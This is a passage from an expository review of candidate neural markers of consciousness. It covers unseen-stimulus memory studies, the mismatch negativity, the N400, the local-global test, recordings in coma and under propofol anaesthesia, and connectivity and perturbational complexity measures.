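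In the other experiment, reported in *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information* (King, Pescetelli and Dehaene, 2016), volunteers had to remember the tilt of a masked grating, a small patch of stripes, and compare it with a second grating 800 milliseconds later. They rated the first grating as completely unseen on about 7% of the trials on which it appeared. On those trials they judged the tilt correctly 58% of the time (d′ of 0.20), slightly better than guessing. They also reported some visibility on 26% of trials without any grating. Because they were so willing to report seeing something, their "unseen" ratings are more trustworthy than usual.

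Between 300 and 800 milliseconds, a classifier could still tell these unseen trials from trials without a grating. It scored 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the clearest gratings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The main analysis could not detect the grating's tilt on unseen trials during the delay, though the tilt became detectable again after the second grating. In this experiment, late patterns of activity lasted 288 milliseconds for unseen gratings and 442 to 477 milliseconds for the others.

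The late pattern for unseen stimuli lasted longer than the one for seen stimuli in one experiment and shorter in the other. The tasks may explain the difference, since Salti's volunteers answered at once and King's had to hold the tilt in mind. Either way, the duration of a late pattern does not reliably indicate whether someone saw the stimulus.

Late activity for missed stimuli also appears in single neurons. Stockart and colleagues describe recordings from the medial temporal lobe during the attentional blink, in which many neurons still responded to missed pictures several hundred milliseconds after the pictures appeared, though more weakly and later than to seen ones. In contrast, the MEG study *The neural representations of detected and missed visual stimuli* found lasting, stable information about a letter only when people reported the letter.

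Mashour and colleagues accept that unseen stimuli can evoke activity that lasts more than a second, and sometimes several seconds. They argue that this activity decays slowly, whereas activity on conscious trials suddenly diverges from it. This account fits the toy calculation and most of the data from Salti's group, but it is harder to reconcile with the strict all-or-none model, in which unheard sounds are indistinguishable from silence. A weak trace might have escaped Sergent's analysis, which measured the pattern that best separated the loudest sounds from noise alone.

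Lateness is no better a marker than duration, because an experimenter can't identify conscious processing from timing alone. A cue that arrives 900 milliseconds after a faint flash can make people see a flash they would otherwise have missed, and a second task can delay conscious access by more than 300 milliseconds. In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) studied an illusion in which the brain combines small offsets in a stream of lines over several hundred milliseconds before a conscious percept emerges.

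### Memory for unseen targets

Working memory holds information for a few seconds so that a person can use it. Most theories assume that it holds only things people are conscious of. Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto (2011), in *Working memory without consciousness*, challenged this by asking volunteers to remember the tilt of a masked grating while visible distracters appeared. They analysed only trials that volunteers gave the lowest of four visibility ratings. After a 5-second delay, volunteers still judged the tilt correctly about 58% of the time, better than the 50% expected from guessing.

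Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) found a larger effect in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*. A square flashed at one of 20 places, followed by a mask. After 2.5 to 4 seconds, volunteers indicated where the square had been and rated its visibility.

| | Correct place |
|---|---|
| Seen squares | 69.1% |
| Unseen squares, all delays | 22.4% |
| Unseen squares, 4-second delay | 21.1% |
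| Guessing | 5% |

A visible distracter during the delay had no detectable effect. In a second experiment, volunteers also had to remember one or five digits. They still found the right place on 25.6% of trials in which they did not see the square, and they did so no less often after 4 seconds than with no delay. Remembering five digits did make their answers for unseen squares less precise.

In the MEG recordings, seen squares reduced the power of slower rhythms (8 to 30 Hz) throughout the delay, but unseen squares did not, even when volunteers later chose the right place. Activity over the back of the head carried information about the position of unseen squares until about half a second after they appeared, and the researchers found no such information during the rest of the delay. For seen squares, the information came and went, so even conscious memory did not involve continuous activity.

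Trübutschek and colleagues propose that temporary changes in the connections between neurons can store a memory without lasting activity. Their model is a ring of neurons, each with a preferred position. A flash makes the neurons for its position fire, which strengthens the connections among them. This strengthening fades exponentially, with about 37% left after 4 seconds, and the neurons can be silent in the meantime. At the end of the delay, a general signal to the whole ring reactivates the group with the strongest connections, which usually represents the right position.

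When the simulated mask was weak, the neurons fired again spontaneously during the delay, as they might on seen trials. When it was strong, they stayed silent until the recall signal. Near the critical mask strength, random noise divided 4,000 simulated trials almost equally between the two outcomes, and recall was above chance in both. The model shows that information can be stored without continued firing, but it doesn't establish that the brain stores it this way, because MEG could have missed weak firing.

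Other researchers did find lasting activity with unseen items. *Maintenance of non-consciously presented information engages the prefrontal cortex* describes an attentional-blink experiment in which memory for items people had not consciously perceived lasted at least 15 seconds. The fMRI signal in the middle part of the lateral prefrontal cortex changed throughout the delay. If the volunteers were unaware of the items, lasting prefrontal activity can't be sufficient for awareness of them.

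Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Unconscious*, measured an EEG signal called contralateral delay activity. When people remember something from one side of the screen, a lasting negative voltage appears over the back of the opposite side of the head, and it grows with the number of items up to about three or four. Volunteers had to remember the tilt of a masked grating for about a second. On trials where they said they had not seen the tilt, the signal was larger for correct answers than for wrong ones. Only 14 of the 24 volunteers had enough usable trials for this comparison, even though the minimum was just 10 of each kind.

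### Were the targets glimpsed?

All these memory studies depend on people's ratings, because people who can report the target's position or tilt better than chance fail the objective standard for unawareness. The simplest objection is that volunteers sometimes saw the target and pressed the wrong button. If every "unseen" trial were either a mislabelled clear sighting or a pure guess, the share of mislabelled trials would be:

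(accuracy on unseen trials − chance) / (accuracy on seen trials − chance)

This is (22.4 − 5) / (69.1 − 5), or 27%, for Trübutschek's first experiment and 52% for Salti's. Occasional slips can't account for so many trials. Volunteers in Trübutschek's experiments also located unseen squares less precisely than seen ones, which would not happen if the correct answers came only from clear sightings.

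Faint glimpses are harder to exclude. Someone with a vague impression of a flash on the left might call it unseen and still choose a location close to the correct one. Trübutschek and colleagues report that volunteers who were better at detecting the square were no better at locating it on unseen trials, but a test with 17 people could easily miss a moderate relationship.

They also searched the MEG data for hidden awareness, and one result was ambiguous. They trained a classifier to tell seen from unseen squares in a task without a memory delay, and applied it to the unseen trials of the memory task. It separated correct from incorrect answers between about 370 and 720 milliseconds, the period of the P3b, with a peak score of 0.57. The same classifier peaked at 0.58 when it separated seen from unseen trials. The researchers considered the first result too erratic for a firm conclusion, and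 a similar classifier based on the 8 to 12 Hz rhythm gave no sign that correct unseen trials resembled seen ones. Still, occasional glimpses of the square on correct trials could produce the first result.

The main argument that participants didn't glimpse the stimulus on unseen trials is that the drop in slower rhythms was missing on those trials. This assumes that the drop accompanies every conscious experience, including a faint one. We can't use one neural marker to establish unawareness and then count the result as independent evidence about markers.

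Trübutschek and colleagues also considered whether people guessed the position immediately and then consciously remembered their guess. If so, the recordings should have revealed the chosen position early in the delay, as they did on seen trials. On unseen trials, the chosen position was undetectable until the response screen appeared. This is fairly good evidence against early guessing in that experiment, but early guessing could still explain the results of the other memory studies.

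Gambarota's volunteers rated their impression of the tilt, so "unseen" trials could include some on which they noticed a grating but not its direction. When no grating appeared, they received a warning if they reported any impression of a tilt and positive feedback if they reported none. Fahrenfort and colleagues found that penalties for false alarms make people more cautious. Cautious people rate some stronger signals as "unseen", so the larger delay signal on correct trials could come from tilts that the volunteers partly saw.

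Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, concluded that the evidence did not support an unconscious memory store, although they thought working memory might operate on unconsciously perceived information. The evidence for activity without awareness is stronger for about the first second, when Salti's group found MEG signals even when participants answered incorrectly. Activity lasting several seconds without awareness is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

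### False alarms in monkeys

Mashour and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Bram van Vugt and colleagues recorded from V1, the mid-level visual area V4 and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of macaques. The monkeys looked towards a faint spot if they detected it and towards a fixed place if they did not. Spots they missed still produced activity in V1 and V4. The weakest signals tended to fade between V1 and V4, while stronger ones reached V4 but did not reach the frontal cortex strongly enough. In the frontal cortex, missed spots evoked only a brief, decaying response, whereas detected spots evoked strong, lasting activity.

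The monkeys sometimes reported a spot when there was none. On these false alarms, the prefrontal cortex ignited spontaneously. Neurons in all the recorded areas had been firing faster beforehand, which brought the system closer to the threshold.

Mashour and colleagues equate this threshold with the response criterion of signal detection theory. The frontal activity followed the monkey's answer rather than the stimulus, as a marker of awareness should if the answer matches the experience. But in a false alarm, random activity may have given the monkey the illusion of a spot, or it may have tipped an uncertain decision without producing any experience. In the second case, ignition occurred without awareness of a spot. Monkeys can't tell us which happened, and people who report a faint stimulus that wasn't there may not be sure either.

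A "seen" answer required an eye movement to the location of the spot, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex helps to plan such movements. The lasting activity might therefore partly have been a plan to look there.

Fang, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex in the emergence of visual awareness*, removed the second ambiguity in people. As in the delayed-answer experiments described earlier, their six patients could not prepare a response until well after a faint grating had appeared. Prefrontal activity still differed between seen and unseen gratings 200 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared, perhaps because the patients were already deciding whether a grating was there.

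Lozito, Lasaponara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report*, compared recordings from electrodes inside the brain and on the scalp in ten patients. Activity that built up gradually between 230 and 490 milliseconds predicted the scalp difference between seen and unseen targets better than the early visual response did. Gathering evidence for a decision would also be expected to produce a gradual build-up.

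Experimenters could test the decision account by changing the rewards for "seen" and "unseen" answers. If the frontal threshold moved with the rewards while sensitivity stayed the same, ignition would track the decision to report. That would make ignition a less convincing marker of awareness, though it would not show what the monkey experienced.

### Clearly visible pictures

The Cogitate Consortium's 2025 experiment, which tested predictions about synchrony in 256 people, also tested ignition. Workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because both events change what a person is conscious of. The researchers found a response when pictures appeared but generally no second ignition when they disappeared. In the visual cortex at the back of the head, some activity lasted as long as the picture, as integrated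 information theory had predicted.

The missing response suggests that awareness can change without prefrontal ignition. The participants all saw the pictures, so the result has no bearing on whether ignition can occur without awareness. A workspace theorist could reply that participants did not consciously register the pictures vanishing because their task did not depend on it, although the prediction did not make ignition depend on a task.

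## Responses to meaning and broken patterns in sleep, anaesthesia and coma

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who were awake but missed a particular stimulus. Sleepers, anaesthetised patients and people in a coma may not be conscious of anything, so studies of them can test markers of conscious state as well as markers of content. They can't perform a task, so researchers usually play them sounds and look for a brain response to a broken pattern or to a word that doesn't fit.

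Doctors distinguish three main conditions after severe brain injury. Patients in a coma have their eyes closed and cannot be woken. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. Minimally conscious patients show some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but cannot communicate reliably. Rohaut and Naccache (2017), in *Disentangling conscious from unconscious cognitive processing with event-related EEG potentials*, note that doctors tell vegetative patients from minimally conscious ones mainly by examining their behaviour at the bedside.

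### The mismatch negativity

When someone hears a run of identical low tones and then a high one, the voltage over the front of the head is more negative 120 to 200 milliseconds after the high tone than after the low ones. This difference, called the mismatch negativity (MMN), appears even if the person is reading and ignoring the tones.

Two mechanisms could explain why the brain responds more strongly to a high tone after a series of low ones. Neurons that respond to the low tone may adapt, responding less with each repetition, while the neurons for the high tone have not yet adapted. Or the auditory cortex may predict the next tone and produce an error signal when the prediction is wrong. Neither mechanism obviously requires the listener to be conscious.

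The MMN disappears when the tones are more than a few seconds apart, while the P3b survives gaps of several minutes. Rohaut and Naccache infer that the MMN relies on a sensory trace that fades quickly, and the P3b on something the listener keeps in mind. They also list recordings of the MMN, or of the P3a that often follows it, during REM sleep, anaesthesia, coma and the vegetative state. REM sleep is a doubtful case because sleepers are often dreaming, but coma is stronger evidence that the MMN can occur without consciousness. The wave's resistance to changes in attention also supports this conclusion, and researchers now treat the MMN as compatible with unconsciousness. Doctors still find it useful for prognosis, because comatose patients who have an MMN are more likely to wake.

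### The N400

The N400 is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word doesn't fit its context. After "She sealed the envelope and posted the", the word "piano" evokes a larger N400 than "letter" does. Similarly, in word pairs, "nurse" evokes a smaller N400 after "doctor" than after "carpet".

Because the N400 wave depends on meaning, some psychologists linked it to a stage after word recognition, while others placed it before recognition. In 1993, Colin Brown and Peter Hagoort found no N400 effect for masked words, which supported the first view.

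In 1996, Luck, Vogel and Shapiro used the attentional blink to test whether only words that people can report evoke an N400. Each trial began with a context word, followed by a rapid stream of characters containing a number and then a second word that was either related or unrelated to the context word. Volunteers then answered a question about the number and said whether the two words were related. When the second word came a few tenths of a second after the number, volunteers did badly at judging whether the words were related, but the N400 was as large as at other intervals. If only reportable words had evoked an N400, it should have shrunk along with accuracy.

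The N400 can therefore occur without conscious access, though Lamme and Block could reply, as they can for unreported triangles, that volunteers briefly experienced the word. This reply is less plausible for masked words, which also produced an N400 in later experiments. In one that Rohaut and Naccache describe, volunteers had to combine the meanings of several words, and the N400 effects were similar whether or not masks hid the words. A later positive wave, the late positive complex (LPC, also called the P600), depended strongly on whether the words were visible.

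Electrodes in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, recorded a similar pattern. Masked words evoked a single response that varied with their emotional meaning, while visible words evoked two in succession. Rohaut and Naccache propose a general two-stage model. The early, local stage processes sounds and meanings unconsciously and produces the MMN and the N400. The late stage involves much of the brain, produces the P3b and the LPC, and occurs only with conscious access.

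A 2015 study used word pairs to test a two-stage model of processing in patients. The N400 appeared in healthy volunteers, minimally conscious patients and vegetative patients, but the late positive component (LPC) was largely absent in the vegetative group. If the vegetative patients were unconscious, the N400 is therefore a poor marker of consciousness. The model's late stage includes the P3b, which depends on the task as well as on awareness.

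### The local-global test

A rare high tone in an ordinary oddball sequence differs from the tone just before it and also breaks a rule that holds over the whole sequence. In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein, Naccache and colleagues designed a test that separates these two kinds of surprise.

Listeners hear groups of five short tones. The first four are always the same, and the fifth either matches them or differs. If L is a low tone and H a high one, part of a block might be:

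LLLLH LLLLH LLLLH LLLLH LLLLL LLLLH

The high tone at the end of the first group breaks a local pattern because it differs from the four tones before it. But after a few groups, a listener who is following the sequence expects the high tone. LLLLL then breaks the rule of the block, although its tones are identical. In another type of block, LLLLL is frequent and LLLLH is rare.

| Group | Frequent group in the block | Local pattern | Global rule |
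|---|---|---|---|
| LLLLL | LLLLL | Kept | Kept |
| LLLLH | LLLLL | Broken | Broken |
| LLLLH | LLLLH | Broken | Kept |
| LLLLL | LLLLH | Kept | Broken |

The local effect is the response to groups ending in a different tone minus the response to groups ending in the same tone. The global effect is the response to rare groups minus the response to frequent ones. Groups with each type of ending are frequent in one block and rare in the other, so differences between the sounds themselves largely cancel out in the global effect.

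The brain can detect a local change by comparing each tone with the last few, but detecting the global change seems to require a record of whole groups of tones over many seconds. In healthy volunteers, the local effect consisted of an MMN and a P3a and occurred whether or not they were conscious of the rule. The global effect, a P3b, occurred only when they were conscious of the rule, and it disappeared in volunteers who were busy with a demanding task.

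Those distracted volunteers were awake and conscious, so only the presence of a global effect is supposed to be informative. Rohaut and Naccache report that nearly all healthy people who attend to the tones show the effect, and that a genuine effect later than 250 milliseconds strongly predicts conscious processing.

### Sleepers and patients

In 2015, Melanie Strauss and colleagues ran the test on healthy people during wakefulness and sleep, recording EEG and MEG simultaneously. The global response vanished during sleep. The local mismatch response remained in light non-REM sleep and in REM sleep, but it lacked a peak that they attributed to prediction error. They concluded that the sleeping auditory cortex still adapts to repeated sounds but no longer predicts them. If so, an MMN during sleep reflects only some of the processes that produce it during wakefulness.

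People woken from REM sleep usually report a dream, so most of them were conscious of something. If the global effect is still absent during REM sleep, it is at best a sign that someone is conscious of the tones, or attends to them closely enough to learn the rule, rather than a marker of being conscious in general.

The local effect appeared in most of the brain-injured patients tested, whether vegetative or minimally conscious. The global effect was largely limited to minimally conscious patients and was rare even among them. A published estimate puts the test's sensitivity for minimal consciousness at 0.14, so it misses about six out of seven of these patients. Many of them may be unable to concentrate on a string of tones for several minutes.

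A few patients diagnosed as vegetative also showed the global effect, and they later improved significantly. Rohaut and Naccache suggest that the bedside examination had underestimated their level of consciousness. That may be true, but their recovery does not show that they were conscious during the recording. A less damaged brain is more likely both to respond to a complex pattern and to recover later. The MMN also predicts recovery from coma, but researchers don't infer from this that comatose patients with an MMN are conscious.

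### A global response in coma

Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues (2015) challenged the claim that the global effect requires consciousness. They studied 24 patients, aged 45 to 87, who were in a coma after their brains had been deprived of oxygen. Doctors had cooled and sedated the patients as part of their treatment. In 10 of the patients, a classifier did better than chance at distinguishing EEG responses to groups of sounds that kept the global rule from responses to groups that broke it.

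Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each patient had a 5% chance of a false positive, about one of the 24 would pass on average. The patients are also more likely to have been truly unconscious than people in a vegetative state, because they were sedated as well as severely brain-injured.

Naccache's group disputed the interpretation in a letter to the same journal, *Neural detection of complex sound sequences or of statistical regularities*. Rohaut and Naccache later explained the group's objection that the classifier probably relied on an early response in the MMN time window, not on the late, sustained P3b. A simpler regularity could produce this early response, because rare and frequent groups of tones also differ in how common their individual tones are.

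Suppose that the rare group appears 20% of the time. In a block where LLLLH is rare, one group in five contains a single high tone, so high tones make up 4% of all tones. In a block where LLLLH is frequent, they make up 16%. LLLLH sounds the same in both blocks, but its high tone is four times as unusual when LLLLH is rare. A brain that tracked only how often each tone occurs would therefore produce a larger MMN in that block, and the classifier could tell a rare LLLLH from a frequent one even if the brain kept no record of whole groups.

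Rohaut and Naccache support this explanation by testing how well a classifier generalises. They trained it to separate rare from frequent groups using only groups with one type of ending, then applied it to groups with the other ending. Its performance dropped considerably in the early time window but did not change in the late one, as one would expect if the early signal depends on particular tones and the late signal on the rule itself.

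In *Reply*, Tzovara's team gave further details of their results and still described them as unconscious processing of global regularities. Naccache's group proposed another way the classifier could have succeeded, but their letter does not show that the comatose brains failed to register the rule. The test of generalisation would be more informative if researchers applied it to the comatose patients' own recordings, separately for early and late activity. A late signal that carried over from one ending to the other would be a serious counterexample, while an early signal that did not carry over would be a more elaborate version of the MMN.

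Both sides' results are compatible if the marker is defined as a late global effect. Clinicians would then have to ignore earlier differences, however reliably a classifier detected them. This definition makes the marker more specific, but it also means that a classifier's success alone provides little evidence about consciousness.

### Speech and tones under propofol

In 2026, news stories reported that the anaesthetised brain can process speech and learn sounds. They were based on *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (Katlowitz and colleagues, 2026). The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe, is important for memory, and is far removed from the areas that first receive sound.

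Seven patients, anaesthetised mainly with propofol, were having part of a temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. After removing the outer part of the lobe, the surgeons paused for up to 30 minutes and inserted a hair-thin probe into the hippocampus, which they were about to remove as well. The probe recorded hundreds of neurons at once. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Is the Unconscious Mind Aware of Its Surroundings?*, researchers played tones to three patients and segments of a storytelling podcast to the other four.

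In the tone experiment, patients heard an ordinary oddball sequence of 300 tones, one every one to three seconds, of which 20% were rare. About 70% of the recorded neurons responded to the tones, although a referee thought the threshold for counting a response might be too lenient. A classifier could tell rare tones from frequent ones with an accuracy of 52% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. The result was significant for the two patients in this analysis combined, but a referee noted that it was significant in only one of them separately.

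Accuracy in detecting rare tones rose over about ten minutes, while accuracy in identifying which of the two tones had played fell. Katlowitz and colleagues first described this as learning, but removed "learning" from the title after referees objected. The increase could reflect a gradual change in how the hippocampus represents the sequence. Referees also suggested other explanations, including changes in the depth of anaesthesia, the loss of some neurons from the recording, and adaptation. The researchers replied that adaptation happens on much shorter timescales and that their software had detected no change in the neurons being recorded.

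The tones tested only the simpler kind of surprise, because a rare tone in this sequence breaks a local pattern as well as a global rule. The MMN is already evidence that an unconscious brain can respond to such a tone. The speech experiment found more complex responses. Many of the 375 neurons or small groups of neurons recorded in four patients fired differently for different categories of meaning or for different parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Words with related meanings evoked more similar responses than unrelated words did.

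Katlowitz and colleagues also reported that firing carried information about words that had not yet been spoken. Neighbouring words in a story are related, so a response to the current word contains some information about the next, and the hippocampus need not have been predicting it. The researchers acknowledged this and tested whether firing was related to how unexpected each word was given the words before it. The relationship was significant in 246 of the 375 units. The average correlation was 0.06, which corresponds to less than half a percent of the variation in firing.

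Small effects are normal for single neurons and can still be real. The comparison with ten awake epilepsy patients, three of whom also took part in the surgical recordings, is a more important check. The awake patients' hippocampal neurons responded to the podcasts in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.04 for unexpected words. This is evidence that anaesthesia left the measured responses largely intact, but weaker evidence that the responses concerned meaning. One referee pointed out that nouns, for instance, might be followed by longer pauses than verbs. Both groups heard the same podcasts, with the same pauses, so neurons that followed the timing of the speech could have produced the same match.

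Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* concludes that comprehension and prediction do not require consciousness. The recordings support only the narrower claim that some information about words, probably including their meaning, reaches the hippocampus under propofol. Nobody knows whether the patients' brains combined that information into an understanding of the story.

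The result also contrasts with earlier hippocampal recordings in awake people, in which neurons distinguished clearly between pictures that people saw and pictures hidden by flash suppression or masking. A referee suggested that two partly independent processes are involved. The hippocampus may recognise patterns regardless of consciousness, while the higher auditory cortex, which responds less during sleep and under propofol, may depend on consciousness more.

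If hippocampal responses do improve over a session under anaesthesia, improvement alone is a poor sign of consciousness. *Clinical Diagnostic and Prognostic Value of Residual Language Learning Ability* uses improvement during learning to infer patients' level of consciousness. In minimally conscious patients, as in healthy people, EEG followed the structure of newly learned words more closely as training went on. Scalp EEG and single-neuron recordings are different signals, but the EEG effect could serve as a marker only if vegetative or anaesthetised people lacked it.

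### Whether the patients were unconscious

Katlowitz and colleagues had no direct way to show that their patients lacked awareness, so they relied on the anaesthesia. The anaesthetist kept the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 calculated from the EEG, between 45 and 60, which is within or close to the usual range for surgery. The recordings took place hours after anaesthesia began and hours before it ended. The researchers had no record of how the index changed during the experiment, but argued that it was unlikely to have changed much in about 15 minutes. The patients also had no memory of the sounds afterwards, according to Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*.

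Doctors use the bispectral index, a measure of brain activity, as a sign of unconsciousness. If researchers use it to establish that a patient was unconscious and then test other neural markers against that result, they are assuming that the index is already a reliable marker.

A lack of memory doesn't prove that patients were unaware either, because propofol interferes with memory even for events that people certainly experienced. In *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans*, Moon, Esfahani-Bayerl and colleagues (2020) gave patients word lists to learn before minor surgery. Patients who received the drug about 13 minutes after learning the words recalled fewer of them on waking, though they could still recognise them. Recall was normal in patients who received it about 105 minutes after learning. The first group had been fully conscious while learning. A brief experience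 during surgery, with propofol already in the brain, would be even easier to forget.

Some patients later recognise words played during anaesthesia more often than chance would predict, without remembering hearing them. This could reflect unconscious processing or a moment of awareness that left only a faint memory.

The opposite error occurs with brain injuries, where a patient who cannot respond may be conscious, a condition doctors call covert consciousness. Adrian Owen and colleagues asked unresponsive patients to imagine playing tennis or walking through their homes. A few patients with a vegetative diagnosis produced brain activity very similar to that of healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions. Rohaut and Naccache cite a meta-analysis in which about 15% of patients diagnosed as vegetative showed signs of conscious processing in brain recordings or scans.

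Suppose that 100 patients have a vegetative diagnosis and 15 of them are covertly conscious. If a proposed marker appears in 10 of the 100, all 10 could be conscious. If it appears in 40, at least 25 of those patients are unconscious, so the marker is not a reliable sign of consciousness. But the true share of covertly conscious patients could be higher or lower than 15%, because that figure comes partly from brain signals whose own reliability is in question, and a task such as imagining tennis misses conscious patients who cannot understand the instructions or keep up the effort.

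This uncertainty makes it possible to defend almost any marker. When a marker appears in a patient who shows no other sign of awareness, as the global effect did in some vegetative patients, its supporters can say that the patient was covertly conscious, and its critics can say that the marker has failed. The supporters' explanation needs evidence other than the marker itself, such as the patient following an instruction to imagine an action. Later recovery is weaker evidence, for the reasons given above.

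Sleep offers a better check, because experimenters can wake people and ask what they were just experiencing. But people who report nothing may have forgotten, and a reported dream doesn't show that the sleeper was conscious of the tones.

Anaesthetists also have a partial check for consciousness. They can tighten a cuff around one forearm before giving a drug that paralyses the muscles, so that the hand can still move, and then ask the patient to squeeze. Some patients under general anaesthesia do so, and most of them remember nothing later. A recording made during this test would be more informative than one that relied on the depth of anaesthesia and later recall, because a squeeze would identify patients who should not count as unconscious. Patients who did not squeeze might still be having an experience, such as a dream, unrelated to the voice speaking to them.

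## Activation, connectivity and complexity of the whole brain

Tests that use tones or words reveal little about whether a patient with damaged hearing is conscious. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring activity across the whole brain, either at rest or after a magnetic pulse that bypasses the senses. These measures are candidate markers of the state of consciousness, not its content.

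### The activated EEG and slow waves

An alert person's EEG consists mostly of small, fast, irregular fluctuations. This pattern, the activated EEG, is one of the oldest candidate markers of consciousness. In dreamless sleep and under many anaesthetics, large slow waves below 4 Hz replace it. These waves appear when cortical neurons switch between firing and silence together, about once a second, so that their voltages add up at the scalp.

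Slow waves are still among the most useful signs that a person has lost consciousness. They grow suddenly when propofol makes people unresponsive. As patients recover from a coma, their EEG tends to speed up until the alpha rhythm (about 8 to 12 Hz) dominates.

There are exceptions in both directions. Some patients in a severe coma after oxygen loss have a widespread alpha rhythm, although alpha is typical of relaxed, awake people. A normal-looking rhythm is therefore not sufficient for consciousness. These patients are weaker evidence against the activated EEG, in the strict sense, as a marker of consciousness, because alpha is slower than the activity of an attentive brain.

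Conversely, some conscious people have large slow waves. A few patients with status epilepticus, a seizure that does not stop by itself, remain conscious while slow waves fill the EEG. One had these abnormal waves for nine years without any change in behaviour or decline in intellect. *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) also lists people who have taken atropine or the epilepsy drug tiagabine, and some children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder. A doctor who relied on slow waves alone would wrongly judge these people to be unconscious.

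One defence of activation as a marker is that it matters only in certain areas. During sleep, electrodes inside the brain can pick up activated cortex while the scalp EEG still shows slow waves. When people wake from slow-wave sleep and report a visual dream, the EEG over the back of the head tends to have been activated just before they woke. Local activation may therefore be a better marker than the overall pattern, but it is harder to measure at the bedside.

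Pal, Li and colleagues (2020) tested the overall pattern more directly in *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*. They kept rats under the anaesthetic sevoflurane at concentrations used in surgery and delivered one of two drugs through a thin probe in the cortex. Carbachol, which mimics the brain chemical acetylcholine, woke the rats when it reached the prefrontal cortex. Carbachol in the parietal cortex did not wake them, and neither did noradrenaline in either place. Yet slow waves also weakened in the rats that did not wake.

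Activation can thus return without wakefulness. It is less certain that activation returned without consciousness, because the researchers relied on the righting reflex, an animal's ability to turn itself back onto its feet. A rat that lies still might be having an experience, as a dreaming person does.

### Coherence and Granger causality

If consciousness depends on communication between distant areas, measures of connectivity should fall when people lose consciousness. Coherence is one such measure. It indicates how consistently two signals vary together at a given frequency f:

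coherence(f) = |Sxy(f)|² / (Sxx(f) × Syy(f))

Sxx and Syy are the power of the two signals at that frequency, and Sxy, the cross-spectrum, measures the rhythm they share. Coherence is 0 when the signals are unrelated and 1 when one is a fixed, delayed copy of the other. Unlike the phase-locking value, it gives more weight to moments when the rhythms are strong.

Granger causality adds a direction. Researchers first predict a signal from its own past, and then from its own past plus the past of a second signal. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the errors in the two predictions, the influence of the second signal on the first is:

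F = ln(V₁ / V₂)

F is 0 if the second signal doesn't reduce the error variance, and 0.22 if it reduces it from 1.0 to 0.8. A positive value doesn't prove that one area acts on the other, because a third area could drive both and reach one of them earlier.

Coherence can rise under propofol and in generalised seizures. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which Granger causality also increased under propofol. In temporal lobe seizures, impaired consciousness goes with stronger synchrony between the cortex and deeper structures. When two areas share a rhythm, activity in one predicts activity in the other well, even though neither carries much information.

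Pal and colleagues found that a marker of consciousness can also be low in awake animals. Sevoflurane reduced coherence between cortical areas at 85 to 155 Hz, and coherence stayed low in the rats that carbachol woke. It recovered only when the researchers stopped the anaesthetic. At least part of the usual fall in this kind of connectivity therefore comes from the drug and not from the loss of wakefulness.

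The result may depend on the frequency. *Brain-scale cortico-cortical functional connectivity in the delta-theta band is a robust signature* reports recordings from inside the brains of people who were awake, in REM sleep, in slow-wave sleep and under deep propofol anaesthesia. Long-distance connectivity in the delta and theta bands, the slowest EEG rhythms, distinguished waking and REM sleep from slow-wave sleep and anaesthesia. It was also higher in minimally conscious patients than in vegetative ones. Including REM sleep makes this better evidence than comparing only waking with anaesthesia, because people in REM sleep are unresponsive but usually dreaming. But a difference between groups of patients doesn't show how often the measure would misclassify an individual.

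### How the perturbational complexity index works

Casali and colleagues wanted a measure that would fall both when areas stop communicating and when they all do the same thing. Their perturbational complexity index (PCI) is based on the brain's response to transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that makes neurons in a small patch of cortex fire. The calculation has five steps:

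1. Experimenters give a few hundred pulses at one site, record the EEG from 60 electrodes and average the responses.
2. A model of the head estimates the electrical currents at many points on the cortex, called sources.
3. A statistical test picks out the currents that are too strong to be chance fluctuations. Each source gets a 1 at every moment when its current is significant and a 0 otherwise, which produces a grid of digits covering about the first 300 milliseconds.
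4. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which is related to the methods that compress computer files, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the grid.
5. The researchers adjust this count for the size of the grid and the proportion of ones.

The last step uses the formula:

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

Here c is the Lempel-Ziv complexity, L is the number of digits, and H is the source entropy, which depends on the proportion p of ones:

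H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The algorithm reads the digits from left to right and divides them into words. Each word is the shortest run of digits that has not already occurred, except that the last may be cut off by the end of the string. Two strings of 16 digits, each half ones, give different results:

| String | Words | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 |
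| 0010111001110100 | 0, 01, 011, 100, 11101, 00 | 6 |

In the first string, everything after the first two digits repeats what came before, so a single word covers it. In the second, new runs keep appearing. With L = 16 and H = 1, the formula gives 0.75 for the first and 1.5 for the second. A value above 1 is possible only because the strings are so short. If the first string's pattern continued for 100,000 digits, c would still be 3 and the formula would give about 0.0005. A random string of that length would score close to 1.

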